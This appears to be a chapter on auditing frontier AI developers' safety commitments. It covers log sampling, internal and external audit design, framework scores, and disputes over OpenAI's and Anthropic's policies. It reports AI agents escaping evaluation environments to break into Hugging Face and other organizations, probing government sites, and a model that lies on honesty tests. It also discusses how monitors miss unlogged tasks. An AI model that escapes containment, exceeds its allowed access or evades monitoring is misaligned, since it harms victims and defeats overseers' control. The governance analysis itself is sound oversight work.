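A clean sample of 60 therefore supports the claim that fewer than about 5% of tasks broke the rule, which could still mean nearly 2,000 of the 40,000 tasks. That rate may be tolerable for expense claims, but a single unmonitored task could matter if the model can carry out a cyberattack. Where the records allow it, the company should have software check every task, and the auditors can use their sample to test whether the software's results are correct.

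A sample of tasks can easily miss a short failure. If the monitor is down for two days in the year and the workload is steady, about 0.5% of tasks run without it, and a sample of 60 has about a 72% chance of missing all of them. The auditors would do better to read the monitor's record of when it was running.

The calculation also assumes that the auditors recognize every breach in their sample. If they can recognize only half from the records, then at a 5% breach rate they will find no breaches in a sample of 60 about 22% of the time.

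### Why an incomplete log defeats the sample

Random sampling from the log gives every logged task an equal chance of selection but cannot select an unlogged one. Suppose one team starts 2,000 tasks, nearly 5% of the company's true total of 42,000, with an old script that neither writes to the log nor switches on the monitor. All the breaches are outside the log, so a sample of 60 will miss them, as will a sample of 299 or a check of all 40,000 entries.

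Breaches are especially likely to be missing from a log. One skipped step can disable both the logging and the safeguard, and anyone who breaks the rule on purpose has a reason to leave no record. Even if only some breaches are missing, a sample is less likely to include one. If 5% of tasks break the rule and four in five of those are never logged, only about 1% of the logged tasks are breaches. The chance that a sample of 60 logged tasks contains no breaches then rises from 5% with a complete log to about 53%.

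To test whether the log is complete, the auditors need records from outside it. They can draw 60 tasks from the computing department's records and look for each one in the log. If all 60 are there, the log is probably missing fewer than 5% of the tasks in those records. But this works only if the two sets of records come from separate systems, since a script that bypassed both would not show up in either. The auditors might therefore compare the bills for rented computing with the work the company says it did.

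Auditors can also test the monitor directly. OpenAI suggests having specialists pretend to be a rogue agent and counting how often monitors detect the harm. If a monitor catches all 60 staged attempts, it probably misses fewer than 5% of attacks of that kind, but a real model might try something the testers never thought of.

### From a failed case to a finding that someone must fix

A case can fail in several ways, which call for different conclusions.

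| What the records show | What the auditors can report |
|---|---|
| Approved safeguards, monitor on, every alert answered in time | No breach in this case |
| Large-scale use began nine days before anyone approved the safeguards | A breach of the rule |
| A software update switched the monitor off | A breach, because the control existed but did not operate |
| The monitor was on, but staff read its alerts four days later | The monitor ran, but human approval failed |
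| Someone deleted the monitoring records before the audit | No conclusion about this case |
| Nobody counted the model's users or tasks | Nobody can tell whether the rule applied |

One breach in 60 cases suggests a rate of about 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be almost 8%, or about 3,000 tasks. The auditors would look for the cause before deciding how serious the breach is. If the monitor failed once for one engineer, it needs a small repair, but if an update switched it off for a whole department, the company has to find every affected task and check what the model did.

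Gomez and colleagues give an example of how auditors write up a finding. In it, routine deletion had removed conversations that investigators needed after an incident. The auditors rate the problem as medium, explain that it makes another incident more likely, and recommend keeping flagged sessions for a period such as 90 days. Managers add a response that names a responsible team and a due date. The report then goes to both managers and the board.

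At OpenAI, directors could act on such a report. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety and Security Committee can demand more information from the company's leaders, and the board can reverse their decisions.

The Institute of Internal Auditors treats follow-up as part of the job, and the last of its 15 principles covers communicating results and monitoring action plans. A manager's email saying the monitor now works would be poor evidence. The auditors could ask an engineer to switch off the monitor in a test, confirm that the system refuses new tasks, and draw a fresh sample from the weeks after the repair. If the test still fails after the due date, the board should hear about it.

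### Schuett's case for auditors on the payroll

Schuett argues that AI developers need an internal audit function because their frameworks give staff a motive to be lenient. Several developers have committed to pausing work if their safeguards are inadequate for a model's capabilities. A pause would be extremely costly, so the people involved have a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate, and they may comply only superficially. Auditors could sit in on their meetings, interview them and read the documents. They could also question how the company decides which capabilities to test for, and challenge convenient interpretations of the results.

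Employees can do this with less worry about leaks than outsiders can. They also stay at the company, so in the worked audit, someone who had been there for two years might already know about the old script, which a visiting team would have to discover. The directors would then hear about the unmonitored tasks from someone who doesn't work for the executive who approved the deployment.

Studies from other industries that Schuett cites give the argument some support, as they associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. But as with employers' compliance programmes, well-run companies may simply be more likely to invest in auditors. None of these studies concerned an AI developer. When Schuett wrote, he found no sign that any leading AI developer had an internal audit function, and he called for research on how effective the function is once a developer had one.

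One objection to internal audits is that the company pays its auditors. OpenAI is building an audit team "from the ground up", according to its 2026 job advertisement, *Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader*. The post is in the Finance department, which need not compromise the team if its head reports to the board. The equity offered with the job is a more serious concern. Gomez and colleagues want auditors insulated from incentives tied to releasing models, but an auditor who holds shares may lose money if a finding delays an important launch. OpenAI could pay its auditors in cash instead, but executives could still pressure them informally, so Schuett recommends adding outside reviewers.

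Another difficulty is that few people understand both auditing and advanced AI. Schuett suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing. In its advertisement, OpenAI asks for at least 12 to 15 years in technology audit, security or related work, but will accept someone who can learn about AI risks quickly. Such a person could check whether the monitor was on, but might struggle to judge whether a capability test underestimated the model. The engineers best able to judge that may have built the test, which would rule them out of auditing it for a time. Most developers would probably have to borrow specialists for model-level questions.

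Audits also take time at companies that release models quickly. Schuett thinks that an internal audit of the GPT-4 release might have added weeks or months to the six months OpenAI spent on safety work and testing. He replies that haste also costs money, noting that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. That loss doesn't show that auditors would have prevented the mistakes. A better reply is that much of an audit need not delay a release. The worked audit examined tasks that had already run, and would delay a launch only if it uncovered a serious failure. However, this means the company learns about unmonitored tasks only after the model has carried them out.

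The most serious worry is that an internal audit could give false comfort. Schuett mentions a concern from research on external auditing that being seen to undergo an audit can matter more to an organization's legitimacy than what the audit finds. He also tells developers that the first to set up an internal audit function would probably get most of the publicity. That gives a company a reason to create an audit team and then give it too little access, much as employers adopted grievance procedures that impressed judges. Schuett answers that companies should not be left to choose, and that regulation may eventually have to require an internal audit function.

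The law could require a developer to have auditors, but directors would still need to know how much the auditors had checked. In the example audit, a useful opinion would be one in which the auditors stated that they checked 60 of 40,000 logged tasks, found one breach, and could not confirm that the log was complete. If managers shortened this to "internal audit found a high level of compliance", the directors would have no reason to ask whether any tasks were missing from the log.

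## What oversight AI developers have set up, and how it performed in 2026

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, senior staff review safety decisions before a major release. In 2026, outsiders learned more than usual about how well this oversight works. OpenAI argued publicly about what one of its own rules meant, Anthropic dropped its central commitment, and models from both companies broke into other organizations' systems. Hugging Face, the victim of the best-known break-in, reported it before OpenAI realized that its models were responsible. Two months later, OpenAI's monitoring detected a model on the live internet within 15 minutes.

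### Who reviews and who decides

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision on releasing a model and accepts any remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group advises him. Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the group also approves the company's account of how a model could cause severe harm, decides whether the framework covers unclear cases, and reviews proposed changes to it.

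The company's leaders appoint the group's chair and members. Members serve one-year terms, and the leaders may reappoint them. A member who kept opposing releases could lose their seat within a year, and the framework does not require the leaders to explain why. The group also helps oversee whether the company follows the framework, so its members would sometimes have to judge a release they had recommended themselves, which internal auditors are not allowed to do.

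The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has authority over the executives. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. The committee can use that power only if the executives tell it about a problem in time.

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI also commits to "track and appropriately investigate" any potential noncompliance, whoever identifies it. This commitment is hard to reconcile with its later policy on raising concerns, in which OpenAI generally promises only to review such reports.

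OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) makes public some of the evidence behind one of the advisory group's decisions. It summarizes tests of the safeguards against using the model for cyberattacks. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that work across many forbidden requests, and found six complete ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built another in about 10 hours. Given up to 200 tries at each request, it got past the safeguards on about 78% of a test set.

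The advisory group still found the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI reasoned that new jailbreaks would be hard to discover, that monitoring would catch many of the people who used one, and that staff could quickly repair any that became public. A compliance reviewer could confirm that the group received the test results and recorded a finding, but it would take an adequacy review to judge whether a defence that specialists can beat in 10 hours is good enough. Outsiders have only a summary from which to judge this, because OpenAI withheld details that might help attackers.

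Anthropic gave more authority to a single officer. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in force until February 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were adequate. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2026) could not tell whether the officer belonged to the first line or the second, because the job included both approving deployments and overseeing how staff carried out the policy.

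Anthropic's anonymous channel for reporting breaches sent reports to this officer, although reports about the officer's own conduct could go to a director. Even when a report was about someone else, a serious breach in a deployment would often involve a decision the officer had approved.

Anthropic also consulted its Long-Term Benefit Trust on changes to the policy. Before deploying each model, Anthropic sent the trust its decision and the report on the model's safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no other developer with a clear oversight body outside its board. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and made Risk Reports central to it. The trust can now have outsiders review these reports.

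Google DeepMind has become less specific about who reviews its models. The second version of its Frontier Safety Framework named three internal councils that might review a model. Stelling and colleagues found that the third version replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". An outsider checking whether Google DeepMind followed its own procedure therefore no longer knows which body should have a record of it, though the councils may still meet and may even have become stricter.

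### What the published frameworks promise about audits

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI measured how much developers had committed to in writing. They scored 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 0% for a criterion the company never mentioned to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Promises softened with "may" or "as appropriate" scored lower than firm ones. One researcher scored the criteria on governance, another scored the rest, and two more checked that the scores were consistent across companies.

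Overall scores were low, with Anthropic first at 34%, OpenAI at 33%, and a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54% overall and 75% on governance, where the median was 20%. Banking and aviation have long used boards, risk officers and auditors, so AI developers could borrow these arrangements without waiting for new research.

The table gives the scores on audit for eight of the companies.

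| Company | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% |
| G42 | 25% | 90% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% |
| xAI | 10% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% |
| Meta | 0% | 10% |

Seven of the twelve companies scored nothing on internal audit. OpenAI was one of them, although it scored 90% for both its advisory group and its board committee. It had committed to having people advise its executives and directors oversee them, but not to having anyone independently check whether what the directors heard was true. Its plan to build an audit team came later. Microsoft scored highest because its framework falls under the company's ordinary internal audit, although Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether those auditors would examine AI risks or only procedures.

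G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, commits to yearly external audits of whether it follows its framework, and to seeking outside expert advice on its models' capabilities and safeguards. Stelling and colleagues gave these commitments 90%. G42 also commits to independent internal audits, but only to "verify compliance with our policy". They gave this commitment 25% because following a policy doesn't show that the controls in it are effective. Anthropic's external reviews, planned for roughly once a year, had the same limit, as the company stated that they would cover procedure and not "substantive outcomes".

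Stelling and colleagues disclose in a footnote that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so the framework's high score for external audit comes from people with a stake in it. They published the quotation and reasoning behind every score, so readers can check this one. They also suggest another reason for caution, which is that companies that do not build the most capable models face less pressure to carry out their promises, so ambitious promises are easier to make.

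The researchers read only the frameworks, so neither a score of 0% nor a high score shows whether a company actually used auditors. Companies can fail to follow their frameworks, as xAI did when it released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting evaluation results, which it had committed to sharing. The scores are best read as a measure of how many commitments a compliance unit could hold its own company to, and most of these companies had made few.

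### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Even a firm promise may be hard to check if the company decides what it means. In February 2026, The Midas Project and OpenAI disagreed about GPT-5.3-Codex because they interpreted one requirement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework differently. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. The Midas Project thought this applied to every model rated High in cybersecurity, while OpenAI thought it applied only to those that also have long-range autonomy.

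OpenAI published its reading of the rule in the model's system card, so outsiders learned of it only when the model was released. OpenAI wrote there that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and would clarify its intended meaning in future versions. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the Midas Project's reply that the company should have clarified an unclear rule before the release.

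The facts were much less disputed. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of the model, but the monitor examined the model's actions only after they had happened. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that such monitoring could not prevent harm as a proper safeguards report for internal use would require. A compliance officer would therefore have had good reason to report a breach if they accepted the Midas Project's reading, but could have reported that the rule never applied if they accepted OpenAI's.

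In the framework, OpenAI also lists long-range autonomy among the capabilities it is still studying. As a potential response, it says it will require a misalignment safeguards report if a model is rated High or Critical in any tracked category. OpenAI can argue that a model without autonomy wouldn't trigger this, because the requirement appears under the heading of autonomy. A critic can answer that the only condition written into the sentence is a High or Critical rating.

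In practice, the two readings differ mainly on the burden of proof. The framework's appendix lists "lack of autonomous capability" as one of the claims that can support safeguards against a misaligned model. Even on the Midas Project's stricter reading, then, OpenAI might have met the requirement by writing a report that showed the model couldn't act on its own for long. OpenAI would have to submit that evidence for review, whereas on its own reading it can go ahead as long as it has found no sign of autonomy.

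That difference mattered because OpenAI, by its own account, had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI had been more cautious about cybersecurity, where it rated the model High because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. If it had applied the same standard to autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards.

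Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. He and the Midas Project campaign for stricter rules, and OpenAI had an interest in the looser reading, so neither side's confidence is strong evidence. OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework. The problem is that the people who chose between the readings had a release that depended on the choice.

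The question arose again in July, when OpenAI models worked for days without human direction during the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was treating one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy (Nolan, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...*, 2026). Under OpenAI's reading, both conditions now seemed to hold. The company could still argue that testing a model is not large-scale internal deployment, so a compliance unit would also need a ruling on that phrase.

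### When a company can rewrite the rule

Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It openly removed that commitment in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

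Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Staff knew that an unwelcome test result could require the company to stop while its rivals carried on. Karnofsky doesn't believe they made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

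If he is right about the pressure, there is a case for removing the commitment. People may assess a model more honestly when less depends on the result, and an honest report that a model is dangerous is more useful than a strict rule that nobody is willing to trigger. But the honest report no longer obliges the company to do very much. A compliance unit could find full compliance in both January and March, even though by March the company was free to continue in a situation where it would previously have had to stop. The company's directors would notice the change only if someone compared the two policies as well as the two compliance reports.

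Anthropic published a long explanation of its rewrite, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with less visible changes at other companies. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it weigh how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. Without a record of reasons, a reader can't tell whether a company changed its commitments because it had learned something or because it wanted fewer constraints.

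A company may also keep two safety policies and choose which one is legally enforceable. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher, a critic, describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Stelling and colleagues, who had no part in her criticism, also judged the older policy more comprehensive.

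OpenAI took a similar step. In February Nolan described the commitments in its Preparedness Framework as legally binding in California. On 28 May OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for legal purposes and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. The new document's section on safety mitigations has no equivalent of the clause that caused the February dispute. OpenAI writes there that it tailors its measures to a model's capability and deployment "as appropriate". OpenAI could now pass a check of legal compliance without anyone having to decide who was right in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

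More precise wording would help, but it would not be enough. In August 2025 xAI adopted an unusually clear rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and said the limit did not apply to coding models. No auditor could have misread the limit, but xAI had kept the right to decide which models it covered. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control may be greater when a model acts on its own, as coding models often do.

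Google had committed to run new safety evaluations when an update materially increased performance. On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had done further safety evaluations. A week after the Deep Think update, Google published Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. A compliance unit with access to Google's internal records could quickly establish which model Deep Think used and check the company's answer before it went to the public.

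OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires it to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had reached that level, but said this was a preliminary assessment and not a classification. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In February, OpenAI had treated a model as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached the High level.

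OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing the model to selected customers two days later. It may still have complied with the clause, which requires a halt only until the company has specified suitable safeguards. To find out, a checker would need to know when OpenAI settled on a Critical standard and what work on Astra continued before then. The checker would also have to establish which wording applied on each date because, according to Free Press Journal, OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the whole framework.

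Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to resolve such disputes before a model ships. A compliance unit can at least make it harder for the company to resolve them in whatever way suits it. The unit could write down and date the company's interpretation of each unclear clause before anyone tests the next model. It could then tell the board when an executive proposes a different interpretation after seeing the results.

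### Who noticed first

Developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before the public sees them. Anthropic, for example, used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues. During that time, outsiders usually cannot notice a problem unless it reaches them. Some of the incidents of 2026 did reach outsiders, which makes that year's incidents a useful test of internal detection.

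| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face first, then OpenAI on 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's models break into three organizations | From April | Anthropic | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| An OpenAI model in training reaches the live internet | 20 September | OpenAI's monitoring, within 15 minutes | By 25 September, from OpenAI |

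OpenAI had been testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks in what it believed was a closed environment. The Russian magazine Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reports that in July Hugging Face announced it had suffered a fully autonomous attack, and that OpenAI did not say until days later that its own models were responsible. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents a week after it ended. The dates for the Hugging Face incident come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and from press coverage.

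OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system to measure what its earlier checks had missed. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had left their closed environment and more than 30 hours before they entered Hugging Face's systems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Someone acting on such an alert would have had that time to prevent the break-in.

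The most likely gap was in what OpenAI monitored. In February, its large-scale monitoring covered employees' use of Codex, its coding tool. It now covers all evaluations and all frontier-model training runs that use reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training). The Hugging Face attack began in an evaluation. An internal audit could have found this gap by comparing a list of where models ran with a list of where the monitor ran, without knowing how a model might escape.

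The replay is weaker evidence than a live test. OpenAI's engineers knew what the agents had done when they built the new system, so they may have tailored it to this attack. The result also does not show how often the monitor raises false alarms, and a team that receives hundreds of false alarms may miss a real one. In February, OpenAI reported false-alarm figures for a different monitor, which checks for cyber misuse by customers. On deliberately difficult examples, about three-quarters of the answers it flagged were harmless.

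The new system performed well during the incident on 20 September. It flagged the model within 15 minutes, and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company has also built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, so noticing a problem and deciding what to do about it now take longer than stopping the model.

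According to Profile, OpenAI estimates that monitoring at this speed takes extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. In November OpenAI wrote that it was also holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until the model could meet the company's safety standards. Decisions to delay a product are better evidence of working oversight than an organization chart, although the explanation for these delays comes from OpenAI itself.

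OpenAI's record that autumn was mixed. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), linked the September pause to other incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI disclosed those incidents itself, but not until September. Fast detection inside a company does little to help the owner of an affected website until someone tells them.

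Anthropic's case is the hardest to assess. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its models had breached real systems during evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the evaluations had been set up wrongly and that the breaches went back to April, so some were not public for about three months. The staff who ran the evaluations, and any monitoring Anthropic had at the time, either missed the breaches or did not get them disclosed.

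But Anthropic found the breaches and announced them without being forced to by a victim's public report, which counts in favour of its internal review. The order of events suggests that OpenAI's accident prompted Anthropic to search its own records, as a good compliance unit should when a competitor has one. If regulators and journalists treated the three breaches only as evidence against the company, they would give every other developer a reason not to look. Reports to employers' hotlines can be misread in the same way, since firms with more internal reports tended to have fewer lawsuits later.

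For this reason, the number of incidents a company discloses is a poor measure of its safety. But a company could estimate how many it misses by comparing two independent ways of finding them, such as automated monitoring and reports from staff or outsiders. If monitoring finds *m* incidents, people report *n*, and *k* appear on both lists, the total is roughly *mn*/*k*. With 12 incidents from monitoring, 10 from reports and 6 on both lists, the estimated total is 20. The two lists together contain 16 incidents, so about 4 are on neither list.

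The estimate is too low if both methods tend to miss the same incidents, as they would if nobody recorded what a model did in some part of the company. The formula also works only if both methods found at least one of the same incidents, and here outsiders found the Hugging Face attack while monitoring found the September incident. To make an overlap more likely, companies could pool their figures or include near misses, which are more common than break-ins.

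In July, directors at other developers could have run a simpler test by asking their staff to search old evaluation records for signs that a model had reached a real system. A report that staff found nothing would be useful only if it listed the evaluations they had searched and those with no surviving records.

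## How external audits are designed, and what makes an auditor independent

A developer's staff can check its safety processes carefully and still fail to convince outsiders. An external auditor can offer better evidence, but only with enough access to test the company's claims and enough independence to report the results. The best evidence on independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit 29% of the time. When researchers changed how the auditors were hired and paid, and had others check their readings, false reports fell by 80%.

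### Six decisions that shape a review

Homewood and colleagues describe how an outsider could check whether an AI developer follows its safety framework. They call this a third-party compliance review because "audit" usually implies a more formal process and a higher level of assurance. A company that commissions a review must decide who does it, what the reviewers may see, how they judge compliance, what the company discloses, how it responds to failures, and when reviews take place.

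No existing type of firm has all the skills needed for an external audit. The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) know how to review compliance and protect secrets, but have little experience with advanced AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research understand the models, but had never done a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues wrote in 2025. Law firms are good at investigations, and legal privilege may protect what they find, though it could also help a company keep bad findings private. An accounting firm could hire an evaluation firm as a subcontractor, but when several firms share a review, it may be unclear which is to blame for a missed fault.

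The evidence for an external audit falls on the same scale as for an internal one, from organization charts at the bottom to logs and live tests at the top. Giving outsiders access poses a greater security risk, so a company is more likely to provide only evidence near the bottom.

After the review, the company could disclose nothing, announce that a review took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report with its planned fixes. The World Association of Nuclear Operators keeps the results of its reviews confidential, but a power plant may announce that it has had one. The public learns more from a summary, especially if the reviewer writes it, because the company then has less opportunity to leave out bad findings.

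A company that fails a review could carry on as before, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies everywhere. The actions might include releasing a model or letting employees use it. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the company name the actions and the key areas before the review. Otherwise it could decide afterward that the areas it failed were not key.

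If the company chooses when reviews happen, it can wait until its records look good. If the date is fixed each year, staff can behave unusually well for a few weeks beforehand. Reviewing before each major release makes use of this habit, because staff will then take the most care when the risk is changing. However, companies will resist reviews that could delay a launch.

### Turning a promise into something a reviewer can check

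Suppose a developer promises that its safety case will remain accurate after it releases a model. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. A reviewer could test the promise directly only by working through the whole argument again. In an invented example, Homewood and colleagues break it into five controls, each of which the reviewer marks as implemented or not:

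- Two named team members monitor the safety case.
- The on-call engineer has a procedure for escalating incidents.
- Product managers have a system for sorting user feedback.
- Staff review the threat model, the company's account of how harm could occur, every quarter.
- Staff meet to check the safety case after each release.

The reviewer can check each control against particular records. The quarterly review should produce four dated reports a year. If the company released three models but has minutes from only two meetings, it failed the last control, and the reviewer can establish this without deciding what "accurate" means.

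However, a company could implement all five controls and still have an outdated safety case. Staff might review the threat model in March, learn in April of a trick that defeats the model's safeguards, and not update the safety case until June. A reviewer could catch this by picking several incidents from the past year and checking whether staff revised the safety case after each one. This would test the original promise more directly than counting meetings.

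Who writes the controls also matters. Homewood and colleagues propose that the company, or a firm it hires, identify or design them before the review begins, which could let the company choose controls it already meets. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to be free to set their own criteria. A reviewer could combine the two approaches by starting with the company's list and adding a control wherever the company could break a promise without failing any control already listed.

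A reviewer can judge compliance in two other ways. The first is to grade each promise as the company wrote it, which is cheap and produces results outsiders can easily follow, but depends heavily on opinion. The second is to place each process on a five-level maturity scale, from improvised to continuously improving. Homewood and colleagues think the scale probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs, because the company has to define several levels when only one of them marks compliance.

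### The cheapest review and the fullest

Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three packages. The table shows the least and most demanding.

| Decision | Minimalist review | Comprehensive review |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm with specialists in each field |
| Evidence | Structural information, such as organization charts and board minutes | Structural, procedural, operational and technical information |
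| Test | The framework as written | A detailed set of controls |
| Disclosure | An announcement that a review took place | A public summary, with details for key parties in confidence |
| After a failure | No delay | Certain actions wait until key areas comply |
| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months |

If a developer's monitor were off for half the year, a minimalist reviewer would read the monitoring policy and the minutes of the board's approval, and would find nothing wrong. The developer could then truthfully announce that one of the world's largest accounting firms had reviewed its compliance. Customers who took the firm's name as proof would be worse informed than with no review. A comprehensive reviewer would find the gap in the monitor's logs, and the developer would already have agreed what to delay in that case.

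Homewood and colleagues offer the minimalist package as a starting point, and think leading developers could manage either that or the intermediate package in a first review. They also point out that the choices constrain one another. AI specialists add little if they can see only organization charts, and nobody can test detailed controls without detailed records. They therefore suggest that a company planning a full set of controls start with a light one and build on it.

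### How much an audit allows someone to conclude

Two audits can reach the same reassuring conclusion after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can distinguish such audits. The levels measure confidence in an audit's conclusions, not safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

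| Level | Time and access | Example of a possible conclusion | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with queries to several versions of a model and some internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Most of what the company states about itself |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with partial access to the system's internals, samples of logs and interviews across the company | The company's capability tests gave the same results when repeated, and staff followed the release rule for this model | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor |
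| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access to every model and continuous monitoring | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several audit teams, surprise inspections and tamper-evident records | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | That nobody has an unknown way to evade the checks |

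In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice in AI. Outside evaluators mostly tested specific models for specific dangers, on terms they had negotiated with the developer. Some had begun to receive more information. METR, for instance, reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, drawing on test results, deployment information and descriptions of the safeguards. But Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a developer's safety culture. They noted that work at this level would not qualify as an audit under the standards of some other fields.

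An AAL-1 auditor examines a system and says little about the company that built it. The auditor can therefore assess the system correctly but still misjudge the risk, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, a developer may protect its public chatbot well but let employees use a stronger model with fewer restrictions, or leave the chatbot's model weights poorly guarded. The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal evaluation, so even a flawless audit of OpenAI's public products could have missed the danger.

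At AAL-2, auditors check more for themselves. They look beyond a single model, repeat some of the developer's tests, and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. This should expose carelessness, policies that staff ignore, and selective reporting of results, at least in the areas the auditors sample. It will probably not expose a long-running deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 if companies invested in standard methods and ways to protect their secrets.

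### Why the two highest levels were out of reach

At AAL-3 and above, auditors must show that the company has left nothing important out. An internal auditor has the same problem on a smaller scale when a task log is incomplete. To rule out a secret training run, an external auditor would have to account for nearly all of the company's computing power. Even that would not reveal whether an employee had switched off a safety feature for an afternoon or carried a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

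Researchers are developing cryptographic methods that would let a company prove how it used its computers without revealing what it was training, but these methods are still too inefficient for the largest models. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that keeps each side's material hidden from the other during an evaluation, but only on small models not used in products.

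A developer can also change a model's instructions, filters or access to tools in minutes, and any of these changes could make an earlier audit finding wrong. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lapse automatically when something important changes. This requires continuous monitoring and agreement on which changes matter, neither of which existed when they wrote.

The evidence most likely to convince a sceptic is often also what a rival or foreign government would most like to steal. Regulators of large banks and American nuclear plants handle this partly by placing their own staff on site. An AI developer could similarly host carefully vetted auditors and divide sensitive files among them so that no individual sees everything. Rewards for whistleblowers would help expose deliberate concealment, since a secret training run would be hard to carry out without several people knowing.

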